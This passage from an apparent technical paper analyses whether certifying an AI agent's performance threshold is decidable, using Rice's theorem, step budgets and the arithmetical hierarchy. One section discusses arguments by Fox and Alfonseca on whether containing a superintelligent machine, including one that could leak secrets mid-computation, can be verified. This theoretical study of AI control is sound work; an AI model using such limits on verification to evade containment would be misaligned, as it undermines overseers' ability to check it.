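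Switching to the full set of nine axioms does not help. They also compare averages and probabilities for runs with and without tools, before and after practice, and on altered tasks and combinations of tasks. But if the lists of tools, goals and alterations are finite too, and all the runs have step limits, a certifier can carry out every run. Randomness in the agent does not help either. In a million steps, an agent can toss at most a million coins, so the certifier can go through every possible sequence of tosses. This would take absurdly long, but a computable procedure only has to finish eventually.

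Majumdar might object to a certifier with so much time. Earlier, the paper sensibly restricts certification to the agent's own budget, or another stated budget, so that unbounded resources don't trivialise the question. But Theorem 7.1 does not include this restriction. It rules out every computable certifier, whatever its running time. A result about certifiers with limited time would belong to complexity theory and would need another proof, since Rice's theorem does not account for running time.

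### What the budget does to the reduction

The proof of Rice's theorem turns a program p and an input x into an agent t, which first simulates p on x and then behaves like some good agent g. Without a step budget, t is good exactly when p halts on x. This equivalence can fail under a budget, because the simulation uses up steps that t needs for its task.

Suppose the limit is a million steps per task, g needs 200,000 of them, and simulating one step of p takes ten steps. Then t has 800,000 steps for the simulation, enough to simulate 80,000 steps of p. If p halts within 80,000 steps, t still has time to do what g does. If p halts later, or never, t runs out of time and scores 0. A certifier that judges t correctly therefore reveals whether p halts on x within 80,000 steps. Anyone can find that out by running p for that long, so there is no contradiction.

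One can also read the budget as a condition that agents must meet to be admissible. If p runs for too long, t exceeds the budget and is not admissible. The certifier then doesn't have to return a correct answer for t, so the reduction fails on this reading too.

In the proof of Lemma 12.3, Majumdar treats an interaction that exceeds the budget as a computation that diverges, meaning it never produces a result. But a certifier can detect that an agent has exceeded its budget by counting steps, whereas no general method detects that a program will run forever. So some partial computable functions do not correspond to any admissible agent. One example is the function that returns 1 on programs that halt on their own text and is undefined on all others. If an admissible agent computed it, counting steps would decide which programs halt on their own text, which is impossible.

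### A version of the theorem that holds

The reduction works again if agents have unlimited time. The following version makes the assumptions explicit:

> Fix a collection of tasks, a task distribution μ and a threshold θ. Suppose that:
>
> 1. every program counts as an agent, including programs that never answer;
> 2. the score on a task depends only on the interaction history, not on how long the agent takes to choose each action;
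> 3. an agent that never chooses its first action scores 0;
> 4. θ is greater than 0, and at least one program has a mean score of at least θ.
>
> Then no procedure that always stops can correctly determine, for every program, whether its mean score is at least θ.

To prove this, let g be a program with a mean score of at least θ, and build t from p and x as in the proof of Rice's theorem. Before each action, t simulates p on x, and if the simulation finishes, t returns the action that g would choose.

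If p halts on x, t chooses the same actions as g, only later. By the second assumption, t has the same score as g on every task, so its mean is at least θ. If p does not halt on x, t never chooses its first action. By the third assumption, it scores 0 on every task, so its mean is 0, which is below θ. So t meets the threshold exactly when p halts on x, and a procedure that could decide whether any given agent meets the threshold would also decide the halting problem.

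Pérez-Acle uses the same construction for any rule that depends only on a program's visible behaviour, provided the rule permits some programs and forbids others. The observer in that setting has no clock, which corresponds to the second assumption above. Pérez-Acle also shows that limiting the number of steps makes rules such as "never open the safe" decidable, because one can then run the program up to the limit.

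The proof constructs t without computing a score, so the theorem holds even if the task distribution and the scores are uncomputable. For instance, it covers a threshold on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence if silence earns no reward. Knowing all the uncomputable weights would not make that threshold decidable.

The same proof works for a tail condition with θ′ > 0 and δ < 1. A silent agent scores below θ′ with probability 1, which is more than δ, so it fails the condition.

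The assumption that silence scores 0 can be relaxed. If silence does score 0, θ must be greater than 0, because every program meets a threshold of 0 and the question is trivial. But some tasks reward inaction, such as leaving a valve alone, and a silent agent might have a mean of 0.4. For a threshold above 0.4, the proof is unchanged. For a threshold of 0.4 or less, the silent agent passes, so the proof needs a g that fails, and t then fails exactly when p halts. In both cases, the silent agent and g must fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

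The proof also works with a small penalty for delay. If slowness can lower an agent's score by at most 0.1, the proof can use a g whose mean score without the penalty is at least θ + 0.1. Then t still passes whenever p halts, however long that takes. If the penalty grows until it cancels the whole score, t passes only if p halts soon enough, and the proof fails as it does under a step limit.

Whether the theorem holds therefore depends on which resources the budget limits. The simulation of p runs inside the agent and uses no samples or tool calls, so the theorem holds if the budget limits only those. A limit on computation or time breaks the reduction, as does a limit on memory, since the simulation may need more memory than the agent has. Majumdar permits budgets that leave out some resources, so Theorem 7.1 is correct for some of the cases it covers. But Majumdar also insists that a claim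 of generality without an explicit resource budget is not a stable predicate, because more computation changes an agent's scores, whereas the undecidability proof works only if the agent's computation is unlimited.

### Fox's objection and the replies to it

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objected to Alfonseca and colleagues on related grounds. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait, and calls a trait syntactic if it is not semantic. Rice's theorem does not apply to syntactic traits.

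According to Fox, intelligence is probably a syntactic trait, because it requires a certain speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over every reply, people might have admired the replies without calling the system intelligent. Fox calls a trait time-bounded if there is a computable function t such that every machine with the trait takes at most t(n) steps on an input of n symbols. A non-trivial time-bounded trait is never semantic, because adding idle steps can push any machine over the limit without changing what it computes. Fox conjectures that intelligence, morality and superintelligence are all time-bounded, and is more confident about superintelligence than about ordinary intelligence, since a superintelligent machine would also have to beat people at bullet chess.

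Fox concedes that Rice's theorem applies if a contained machine is one that never produces a harmful output, because containment is then semantic. But Fox prefers a stricter definition, under which the machine must also not leak dangerous information during its computation. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then return a harmless answer. Another machine could return the same answer without ever writing the secret. Only the second is contained, so containment in this sense is syntactic.

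Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not cover such traits. It does not follow that they are decidable, and Fox does not claim that it does. For instance, "contains an if-statement and outputs 1 on some input" is a syntactic trait. It is undecidable, because one can add an idle if-statement to any program and is then left with the question of whether the program ever outputs 1. (Fox's own example is the trait of having n states and halting on every input. The proof there is shaky, since it assumes that if a decision procedure exists for each n, a single procedure works for all n.)

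Alfonseca and colleagues can reply that their main theorem doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. It requires only that HaltHarm be harmful if it reaches the instruction HarmHumans() and harmless if it doesn't, so it doesn't matter whether harm is a semantic property. Fox's stricter definition would matter only if simulating T could itself leak a secret.

Their claim about intelligence rests on Rice's theorem, so if intelligence is time-bounded, the claim needs a new argument, such as the following. Let g be an intelligent machine that answers every input well within the time limit. Given p and x, we can build a machine m that, on an input of n symbols, first simulates p on x for n steps. If p has not halted by then, m returns the same answer as g. If p has halted, m returns nonsense. Either way, m is only a little slower than g and stays within the limit.

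If p never halts on x, m always gives the same answers as g, slightly later. The argument assumes that m is then intelligent, which is hard to deny for someone who defines intelligence by answers and speed. If p halts after s steps, m returns nonsense on every input of s or more symbols, which is nearly all inputs, so m is not intelligent on any plausible definition. A procedure that recognised intelligent machines would therefore decide the halting problem. Pérez-Acle uses a similar program to show that no method can confirm, for every program that answers all requests, that it does so.

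Fox hopes to settle the question with another theorem, which covers some syntactic traits. The theorem applies if a trait contains all the machines that compute at least one function, and only finitely many other machines. But no time-bounded trait contains all the machines for any function, because every function has some machines that are too slow. If intelligence is time-bounded, as Fox conjectures, the theorem cannot apply to it.

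The machine m cannot be used against the four-task certifier. Fox's traits concern infinitely many inputs, and m has more time for the simulation as the inputs get longer. With only four tasks and a fixed limit, a failure that would appear only on longer inputs never appears. So whether a threshold is decidable depends on how many tasks there are and whether the time limit grows, as well as on whether there is a limit at all.

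Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricting the class of programs helps here. They argue that a superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express every possible program, and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about the language is weak, since an operator can stop a program after a million steps whatever language it is in. The point about the input is better, because if an agent may face any situation the world can produce, nobody can list the tasks to run it on.

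### Undecidable does not mean unattainable

Some arguments conclude from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can have general intelligence. One goes roughly like this. Suppose a computable policy returns an answer to each problem in an infinite collection. For a given ε, the property that the policy's answer is within ε of the best one on every problem is semantic and non-trivial, so it is undecidable. Therefore no computable policy has it.

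The last step is a mistake, because many programs can have an undecidable property. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list of numbers correctly, yet introductory programming textbooks contain programs that do. The conclusion also contradicts the argument's premise that the property is non-trivial. Majumdar does not make this mistake, since Theorem 7.1 assumes that some agent satisfies the AGI predicate.

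For some collections of problems, no program can solve every problem correctly. For example, if problem n is to determine whether the nth program halts when given its own text, a program that solved every problem would decide the halting problem, which no program can do. This follows from the choice of problems and does not require Rice's theorem. It also does not rule out a high average score.

Suppose problem n comes up with probability 1/2^n, starting from n = 1, and a correct answer scores 1 while anything else scores 0. An agent that has a table of the first ten answers and says "no" to every other problem has a mean score of at least 1 − 1/2^10, or about 0.999. A long enough table can reach any threshold below 1, and such a table always exists, even if nobody knows the correct entries. A threshold of 0.999 is therefore attainable on these problems. Since the table agent can serve as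 g in the proof above, it is also undecidable whether agents with unlimited time meet that threshold.

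## How undecidable the predicate is for unrestricted agents

If agents have unlimited time, no procedure can decide for every program whether it meets a performance threshold. A procedure might still confirm every agent that passes, if it is allowed to run forever on the others. Whether such a procedure exists depends on whether the requirement is "above 0.75" or "at least 0.75", and on the score an agent gets for a run that never ends.

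### Estimating the mean from below

Suppose there are infinitely many tasks, numbered from 0, and we can compute the probability of each. For now, the tasks and the agent are deterministic. Every episode has a fixed number of actions, and we can compute its score once it is over. An agent that never completes an episode scores 0 on it.

We can then estimate the agent's mean score in stages. At stage s, we run the agent on each of the first s tasks for s steps, multiply the score on each finished task by that task's probability, and add up the results. A finished task keeps its score and an unfinished one contributes nothing yet, so the sum never decreases, and it converges to the true mean from below.

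For example, let task i have probability 2^(−i−1), which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose an agent solves every task perfectly, so its true mean is 1, but needs 10^i steps for task i. At stage 1,000 it has finished tasks 0 to 3, and the sum is 0.9375. At stage 1,000,000 it has finished tasks 0 to 6, and the sum is about 0.992.

The mean is above θ exactly when the sum exceeds θ at some stage. This condition is existential, so "mean above θ" is a Σ1 property and therefore semi-decidable.

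"Mean at least θ" is different, because an agent's mean can be exactly θ even if its sum is below θ at every stage. The slow agent above has a mean of 1, but its sum is always below 1. The mean is at least θ exactly when, for all n, there is a stage at which the sum exceeds θ − 1/n. This condition has the form "for all, there is", so it is Π2.

The difference disappears if there are finitely many tasks and still no randomness. The agent eventually finishes every task it will ever finish, and from then on the sum equals the mean. So for four tasks without a step limit, "at least 0.75" is semi-decidable too.

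*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls a quantity that one can approximate from below in this way "lower semicomputable". The task probabilities don't have to be computable, only lower semicomputable. The weights in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence are an example, because a search can keep finding shorter descriptions of an environment e, and each one raises the estimate of its weight 2^(−K(e)). If rewards are never negative and a program can list the environments in the sum, "universal intelligence above θ" is therefore semi-decidable, even though the number itself is not computable.

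### Expected outcomes of probabilistic programs

Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, worked out the exact levels for probabilistic programs, which are ordinary programs that can also toss coins. Different runs of such a program may end with different values of a variable v. The expected outcome is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, and a run that never ends contributes 0. Kaminski and Katoen compare the expected outcome with a given fraction q:

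| Question | Level |
|---|---|
| Is the expected outcome greater than q? | Σ1-complete |
| Is it less than q? | Σ2-complete |
| Is it equal to q? | Π2-complete |

A property is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and every property at the level reduces to it. So a Π2-complete property is not semi-decidable, and neither is its negation. Since "at least q" is the negation of "less than q", it is also Π2-complete, and "at most q" is Π1-complete.

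The proof for "greater than q" turns an ordinary program Q and an input into a new program that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the new program sets v to 1. On tails, it first simulates Q on the input and then sets v to 1. Its expected outcome is 1 if Q halts and 1/2 if it doesn't, so anyone who could decide whether an expected outcome is greater than 1/2 could decide the halting problem.

To apply these results to agents, we have to express the task distribution as coin tosses. *The Relativity of AGI* assumes that a probabilistic procedure draws the tasks, which is all we need. The program then works as follows:

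1. Draw a task with the sampling procedure.
2. Simulate the agent on this task, and toss coins whenever the agent or the environment makes a random choice.
3. If the episode ends, set v to its score.

The expected outcome of this program is the agent's mean score, so "mean above θ" is Σ1 and "mean at least θ" is Π2 even when tasks and agents involve randomness.

This only shows that mean conditions are no harder than the questions in the table. To show that they are as hard, we need agents whose mean scores encode hard questions.

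### A mean score that depends on every input

Deciding whether a program p halts on every input is Π2-complete. We can turn this problem into a question about a mean score with a construction that Kaminski and Katoen use for the related problem of whether a probabilistic program halts with probability 1.

Their program sets i to 0 and tosses a fair coin repeatedly, adding 1 to i for each tails and stopping at the first heads. It therefore draws each i with probability 2^(−i−1). Then it simulates p on input i. This program ends with probability 1 exactly when p halts on every input, because every input has a positive probability of being drawn.

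For agents, the task distribution can do the drawing. Let task i have probability 2^(−i−1), and let it be something trivial, such as adding 1 to i, with a score of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Given p, build an agent that does the following on task i:

1. Run p on input i.
2. If this run ends, give the correct answer.

The agent scores 1 on task i if p halts on input i, and 0 if it doesn't. Its mean score is therefore the sum of 2^(−i−1) over the inputs i on which p halts. The full sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is 1, so the mean is 1 exactly when p halts on every input. If p fails to halt only on input 3, the mean is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375. If it fails to halt only on input 40, the mean is less than a trillionth below 1.

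"Mean at least 1" is therefore Π2-complete, so no procedure can confirm every agent that meets this threshold or every agent that misses it.

The same is true of other thresholds. For θ = 0.75, the agent leaves task 1, which has probability 1/4, unanswered. On the remaining tasks it runs p on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its mean is 0.75 if p halts on every input and lower otherwise. Any other computable threshold above 0 has a binary expansion with infinitely many 1s, and the agent attempts only the tasks that correspond to those 1s.

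Deciding whether an agent's mean is at least 0.75 is harder than deciding whether it is above 0.75. In practice, one can avoid the harder problem by requiring a mean above 0.7499. This requirement is semi-decidable, and every agent with a mean of at least 0.75 meets it, as do agents with means between 0.7499 and 0.75.

Proving that a program meets an exact threshold can require an infinite family of facts. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) contains a proof rule with this structure. If a program terminates with probability p, then for every ε > 0 some finite part of its execution accounts for a probability of at least p − ε. When p is exactly 0.9, a single finite part need not be enough to prove "at least 0.9", so the proof may have to cover every ε.

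The original proof that "less than q" is Σ2-complete uses a different program, which would not work for agents. It draws two random numbers i and k, and checks whether p halts on input i after exactly k steps. If so, it pays out 2^(k+1), and otherwise 0. The payout cancels the small probability of drawing the right k, so each input i on which p halts contributes 2^(−i−1) to the expected outcome. The program simulates at most k steps of p and ends with probability 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from rare, enormous payouts. An agent's score never exceeds 1, so for agents the difficulty has to come from runs that never end.

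### Tail conditions and combined predicates

A tail condition requires the tasks with a score of at least θ′ to have a total probability of at least 1 − δ. We can also estimate this total in stages, by adding up the probabilities of the tasks the agent has finished with a score of at least θ′.

The classification is then the same as for the mean if the agent and the tasks are deterministic. The condition is Σ1 if the probability of a low score must be strictly less than δ, and Π2 if it must be at most δ, as in Majumdar's breadth axiom. The agent that leaves task 1 unanswered shows that Π2 is the exact level, because its probability of scoring below 0.5 is at most 0.25 exactly when p halts on every input.

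The combined predicate requires both E[f(Π)] ≥ θ and a tail condition. Suppose f never decreases as the score rises, so that silence still counts as the worst result. If both inequalities are strict, the predicate is Σ1, because one can search for a stage that satisfies both. If either is non-strict, the predicate is in general Π2. The combined problem is therefore no harder than the harder of the two conditions. For instance, when f(x) = x and every score is 0 or 1, both conditions are lower bounds on the probability of a correct answer, and only the higher bound matters.

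When a task involves randomness, its score Π is an average over runs, so a tail condition contains one inequality for each task and another for the whole distribution. For example, the requirement that tasks with Π below 1 have total probability less than 1 means that the agent has a perfect average on at least one task that can come up.

Suppose an agent responds to task i by drawing a random number n with the coin tosses described above, running p on the pair (i, n), and then giving the correct answer. Its average on task i is 1 exactly when p halts on (i, n) for all n. So the agent meets the requirement exactly when there is an i such that, for all n, p halts on (i, n) after some number of steps. These three alternating quantifiers put the requirement at Σ3, and it is complete for that level.

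The version with "at most δ" stays at Π2. An agent violates it exactly when some finite set of tasks has total probability above δ and Π is below θ′ on each of them, which is a Σ2 statement. Replacing "at most δ" with "less than δ" therefore makes the condition easier to check without randomness but harder to check with it. Getting back to Σ1 requires making both inequalities strict, so that a task counts as good only if Π is above θ′. Each good task can then be confirmed after finitely many runs.

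### A margin does not restore decidability

A margin around the threshold would exclude agents that sit almost exactly on it, which one might blame for these difficulties. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and no agent submitted for certification is promised to have a mean within 0.3 of it, every agent's mean is either below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Under the promise, an agent's mean is never exactly 0.5, so "at least 0.5" and "above 0.5" are equivalent, and the condition drops from Π2 to Σ1. It is still undecidable. Agent Y from the earlier example with four tasks has a mean of 0.86, so it can serve as the good agent g in the earlier reduction from the halting problem. The resulting agent t has a mean of 0.86 if the program p halts on its input x, and a mean of 0 if it doesn't. Both means satisfy the margin, so a procedure that distinguished them would solve the halting problem.

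A wider margin doesn't help either. If some agent solves every task, the same construction gives means of 0 and 1, the largest possible gap.

An estimate from below comes with no bound on its error. The sum for t may stay at 0 for a billion stages and then jump to 0.86, and no computable function of the program gives a stage by which the jump must have happened. A margin would be enough if we could also approximate the mean from above, because the two estimates would eventually both lie on the same side of the threshold. Kaminski and Katoen's second result rules out such upper estimates in general, because they would make "less than q" semi-decidable, and it is Σ2-complete.

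### Prohibitions and running time

Some requirements concern what an agent must not do. The constraint axiom in *The Relativity of AGI* limits the probability of a violation to δ. If a violation is a visible event, such as opening a safe, an agent that never does anything satisfies the axiom.

We can again work in stages, at each stage adding up the probabilities of the tasks on which the agent has already committed a violation. The sum rises towards the true violation probability, which is at most δ exactly when the sum is at most δ at every stage, so the condition is Π1. This procedure eventually detects every agent that exceeds the limit, but no procedure can confirm every agent that stays within it.

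For a prohibition, "at most" is easier than "less than", whereas for a mean score the strict form, "above", is easier than "at least". A violation probability is less than δ exactly when there is a number r below δ such that the sum is at most r at all stages. This condition has the form "there is, for all", so it is Σ2. Now suppose an agent runs p on input i and opens the safe once p halts. Its violation probability is less than 1 exactly when p fails to halt on some input. Whether p does so is a Σ2-complete question, so the condition can't be simplified.

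Pérez-Acle classified the extreme cases. "Never opens the safe" is Π1-complete, and "answers every request" is Π2-complete, so a duty to act is one level harder than a prohibition. The constraint axiom contains both kinds of requirement. One half is a prohibition, and the other requires the agent to perform well without a violation on a large enough share of tasks. An agent that never responds fails the second half, which is Π2, so the whole axiom is Π2.

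Limits on average running time resemble prohibitions, although a program that never stops fails them. Kaminski and Katoen write the expected running time as a sum over k of the probability that the program is still running after k steps. Each partial sum is a lower bound, so "at most 1,000 steps on average" is Π1. This means one can confirm that an agent is too slow on average, but cannot always confirm that it is fast enough.

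It is harder to determine whether the average running time is finite at all. A program can end with probability 1 and still have an infinite average. For example, suppose it takes 2^(i+1) steps with probability 2^(−i−1) for each i ≥ 0. Each i contributes one step to the average, so the sum is infinite. Kaminski and Katoen proved that deciding whether a program has a finite average on a given input is Σ2-complete, and that deciding whether it has one on every input is Π3-complete.

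### What score should a run get if it never ends?

If silence gets the lowest score, each finished episode can only raise the estimated mean, so whether the mean is strictly above the threshold is semi-decidable. The opposite strict inequality is semi-decidable if silence gets the highest score, since the estimate can then only fall. This argument fails if the score for silence lies between the two extremes, because a finished episode can then move the estimate either way.

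Exams with negative marking are an example. A correct answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 mark. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, these scores become 1, 0.5 and 0. An agent's estimate starts at 0.5 before it has answered anything, and each new answer can move it up or down. If the pass mark is 0.5, correct answers have to make up for wrong ones.

With the same task probabilities as before, consider two agents:

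- The first answers task 0 correctly. On every later task it runs p on the next input and gives a wrong answer if p halts. Its mean is exactly 0.5 if p halts on every input, and above 0.5 otherwise.
- The other answers task 0 wrongly. On every later task it runs p on the next input and gives the correct answer if p halts. Its mean is exactly 0.5 if p halts on every input, and below 0.5 otherwise.

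So "mean above 0.5" is Σ2-complete and "mean at least 0.5" is Π2-complete. Neither these predicates nor their negations are semi-decidable. Under the simpler convention, a procedure could at least confirm every agent with a mean above the threshold, but under this marking scheme no procedure can.

Leaving unfinished runs out of the average has the same effect. It amounts to scoring each unfinished task θ, since the mean over finished tasks is above θ exactly when the mean over all tasks would be above θ with those scores.

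A limit on the variance of an agent's scores causes similar problems even if silence scores 0. If every score is 0 or 1, the variance is 0 for an agent that answers nothing, 0.25 for one that solves half the tasks, and 0 again for one that solves them all. According to *Inferring Covariances for Probabilistic Programs* (2016), upper and lower bounds on the variance of a probabilistic program's outcome are both Σ2-complete, so no procedure can confirm every true bound of either kind.

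The definition of value also matters for idealised agents. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an incomputable agent meant to solve the problem of artificial intelligence with infinite computing power. When AIXI plans over an infinite future, a recursive definition of the value function avoids one of the problems that the original, iterative definition creates.

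### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, but not which of these properties are semi-decidable. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, which Hoyrup credits to a 1956 work by Norman Shapiro, settles this using finite tables, each listing an output for each of finitely many inputs. A program matches a table if it returns the listed output on every listed input, whatever it does on other inputs.

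A semantic property of programs is semi-decidable exactly when a procedure can list finite tables of inputs and outputs such that a program has the property if and only if it matches at least one table.

*The Rice-Shapiro theorem in Computable Topology* (2017) gives the classical version, which is about the sets that programs list and uses finite sets instead of tables.

If such a list exists, we can confirm the property by running the program on the inputs in each table, interleaving the runs, and stopping when one table matches completely. The converse is more surprising, and it has two consequences that explain the pattern in the classification.

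If a program has a semi-decidable property, any program that gives all the same answers and some more also has it. Suppose instead that program a has the property, and program b gives all of a's answers and some more but lacks it. Given any program p and input x, we can construct a program that runs a on its own input and p on x side by side. It returns a's answer if a finishes first, and switches to b if p halts first. This program computes the same function as a if p never halts on x, and the same function as b if p does halt. A procedure that confirmed the property would therefore confirm that p never halts on x, which no procedure can do in general.

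The other consequence is that if a program has the property, some program that gives only finitely many of its answers, and no others, must also have it. Suppose instead that a has the property, but every program that gives only finitely many of a's answers, and no others, lacks it. We can write a program that, on input y, runs p on x for y steps, then loops forever if p has halted and behaves like a if it hasn't. If p never halts, this program computes the same function as a, so it has the property. If p halts after s steps, the program answers only inputs smaller than s, so it gives only finitely many of a's answers and lacks the property. Again, confirming that the program has the property would confirm that p never halts.

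An agent's inputs are the histories so far, and a completed episode involves only finitely many of them. "Mean above θ" therefore fits the theorem. The tables are the sets of completed episodes whose contributions to the mean already add up to more than θ, and further answers can't reduce that sum.

"Mean at least θ" fails because finitely many answers may not be enough. An agent that solves every task has a mean of 1, but if it answered only the first thousand, its mean would be below 1. "Mean less than θ" fails because extra answers can remove the property, since a silent agent has it and a good agent doesn't. Prohibitions fail for the same reason, since a silent agent can always go on to open the safe. Under negative marking, an agent with a mean above the pass mark can fall back below it by giving wrong answers.

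Pérez-Acle proved a version of the theorem for visible behaviour, in which one program extends another if it performs the same visible operations in the same order and possibly more. One example is a confidentiality rule under which a program that receives one of two secret memos must publish the same report whichever memo it receives. A program that publishes nothing obeys the rule. Extending it to publish a line for only one memo breaks the rule, and extending it again to publish the same line for both restores compliance. Because extra behaviour can both break and restore compliance, no procedure can confirm every case of compliance or every case of breach. Deciding whether a program obeys the rule is Π2-complete.

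The theorem covers only semantic properties, so it does not apply to limits on running time, although these can also be classified in the hierarchy. It also depends on including agents that leave some tasks unanswered. Both proofs fail if every agent answers every task, because no agent can then give all of another's answers plus more, and no agent gives only finitely many answers when there are infinitely many tasks.

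## Agents that always halt

A silent agent is useless, so it seems reasonable to consider only agents that answer every task after finitely many steps. If there are still infinitely many tasks, the earlier reduction from the halting problem fails, because it relies on an agent that stays silent if some program runs forever. Exact thresholds remain undecidable, but allowing a margin around the threshold now makes the problem decidable, which it did not do before.

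No procedure can check whether an arbitrary program always halts. We can avoid this problem by giving each agent a clock, a rule that computes a step limit from the task and returns a default answer when the limit runs out. The program itself then shows that the agent halts. However, clocking leaves out some agents that always halt. Given any program that lists always-halting agents, we can write another agent that, on task i, runs the ith agent on the list and gives a different answer. This new agent always halts but is not on the list.

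### A single late failure

Take the same trivial tasks as before, where task i has probability 2^(−i−1) and every score is 0 or 1. Given a program p and an input x, build an agent that does the following on task i:

1. Run p on x for i steps.
2. If p halts at exactly step i, give a wrong answer. Otherwise give the correct one.

This agent needs only a little more than i steps, so it can include a clock. If p never halts on x, the agent solves every task and has a mean of 1. If p halts at step s, the agent fails only task s, so its mean is 1 − 2^(−s−1). This is about 0.992 for s = 6 and about 4 × 10^(−31) below 1 for s = 100.

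A procedure that decided whether a clocked agent has a mean of at least 1 would therefore decide the halting problem. The same is true for a threshold of 0.75. In this case, the agent always fails task 1, which has probability 1/4, and checks on later tasks whether p has halted. Its mean is 0.75 if p never halts, and slightly lower if it does.

The agent's scores form a function that takes a step number t and returns 0 if a given computation halts at exactly step t, and 1 otherwise. Matos uses this function throughout a study of primitive recursive functions. It is easy to compute, but no general method can determine whether such a function ever returns 0.

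Requiring agents to run in polynomial time does not make the problem decidable either. If the task number i is given in binary, running p for i steps takes time exponential in the length of i, so the agent instead runs p for as many steps as i has digits and fails if p halts at exactly the last of these steps. This agent runs in polynomial time, and its mean is still 1 exactly when p never halts.

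Some agents of this kind encode famous problems. Pérez-Acle describes a program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A clocked agent can spread this search over its tasks. On task i, it tests whether 2i + 4 is the sum of two primes and answers correctly only if that number is. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10^18, so the agent solves about the first 2 × 10^18 tasks. Its mean is 1 if and only if the conjecture is true.

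### Approximating the mean from both sides

The exact threshold is still easier than it was for agents that may not answer. After we run an agent on some of the tasks, the remaining tasks can add at most their total probability to the mean. We therefore have an upper estimate of the mean, which counts each unseen task as 1, as well as a lower estimate, which counts each as 0. Both estimates converge to the true mean as we run more tasks.

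If the mean is above θ, the lower estimate eventually exceeds θ, and if the mean is below θ, the upper estimate eventually drops below θ. Both strict inequalities are therefore semi-decidable. For clocked agents, "mean at least θ" is Π1-complete instead of Π2-complete, so we can eventually detect every agent whose mean is below θ.

The procedure can fail only for agents whose mean is exactly θ. For any other agent, we can add tasks until both estimates lie on the same side of θ. The threshold is therefore decidable if we are promised that no agent's mean is exactly θ, even if we don't know how far away the mean is. But without knowing a minimum distance, we can't tell in advance how many tasks we will need. An agent whose mean is a trillionth below θ may need about 40, and others may need millions.

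### Seven tasks and a margin of 0.01

If every agent's mean score differs from θ by more than a known margin, the certifier can determine in advance how many tasks to run. Suppose the margin is 0.01. The first seven tasks have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/128, which add up to 127/128. The remaining tasks have a total probability of 1/128, or about 0.0078, which is less than the margin. The certifier runs the agent on the first seven tasks, adds up the probability-weighted scores, and returns yes if the sum is at least θ.

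If the mean is at least θ + 0.01, the seven tasks contribute more than θ, because the unseen ones contribute at most 0.0078. If the mean is at most θ − 0.01, the sum can't be higher than that. So the certifier is right in both cases. (Six tasks would do if the certifier also added half of the unseen probability to the sum.)

For example, let θ be 0.75, and suppose that an agent has these scores:

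| Task | Probability | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.0313 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.0313 |
| 5 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/128 | 1 | 0.0078 |

The contributions total about 0.820, so the mean lies between 0.820 and 0.828, and the certifier returns yes regardless of what the agent does on task 7 or any later task.

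In general form:

Suppose that (1) every agent in the class finishes every episode after finitely many steps, (2) one can compute an agent's score on any task to any accuracy, and (3) for every ε > 0, one can compute a finite list of tasks whose total probability exceeds 1 − ε, and compute their probabilities to any accuracy. Then there is a single procedure that takes the program of any agent in the class, a threshold θ and a margin ε > 0, and always halts. It returns yes if the agent's mean score is at least θ + ε, and no if the mean score is at most θ − ε.

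The certifier also gives an answer for an agent whose mean lies between these values, but that answer may be wrong. When θ = 1, the agent that fails only when p halts usually has a mean in this range. The certifier can therefore answer without determining whether p halts, because it does not have to distinguish a mean of 1 from a mean of 1 − 2^(−101).

The number of tasks needed depends on the distribution. With these weights it grows slowly as the margin shrinks, and 20 tasks are enough for a margin of one in a million. If task i instead has probability 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the tasks after the first N have a total probability of 1/(N + 1). A margin of 0.01 then requires 100 tasks, and a margin of one in a million requires a million.

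The theorem also gives no bound on the running time. An agent that takes a million years on task 3 can still count as always halting, and the certifier has to wait for it. With a clocked agent, one can calculate the longest possible wait.

### Why a tail condition needs two margins

To check a tail condition, the certifier must compare each task's score with θ′, and then the total probability of the bad tasks with δ. It may be unable to decide either comparison if the two values are too close.

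The agent that always fails task 1 and may fail one later task shows why the probability needs a margin. Its scores are all 0 or 1, so none is near θ′ = 0.5. But the total probability of its bad tasks is exactly 0.25 if p never halts and slightly more if p halts, so a certifier for δ = 0.25 would have to determine whether p halts.

The score also needs a margin. Suppose that the environment in each task shows the agent a random number, which is n with probability 2^(−n−1). If n is 0, the agent answers incorrectly. Otherwise it runs p on x for n steps and answers correctly unless p halts at exactly step n. Its average score on every task is 0.5 if p never halts and 0.5 − 2^(−s−1) if p halts at step s. The probability that a task has a score below 0.5 is therefore 0 if p never halts and 1 if it does, so the condition is undecidable even with the widest possible margin on the probability.

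With both margins, the condition is decidable. Let θ′ be 0.5 and δ be 5%. We ask the certifier to accept every agent for which tasks with a score below 0.5 have a total probability of at most 5%, and to reject every agent for which tasks with a score below 0.4 have a total probability of at least 6%. It can proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the agent's score on each of the first seven tasks to within 0.05.
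2. Mark a task as bad if the estimate is below 0.45.
3. Add up the probabilities of the bad tasks, and return yes if the sum is at most 5%.

This procedure marks every task with a score below 0.4 and no task with a score of 0.5 or more. So an agent we want to accept has a sum of at most 5%. For an agent we want to reject, the seven tasks cover all but at most 0.78% of the probability, so the sum is at least 5.2%. If the agent and the tasks are deterministic and the certifier can compute each score exactly, the certifier needs a margin only on the probability.

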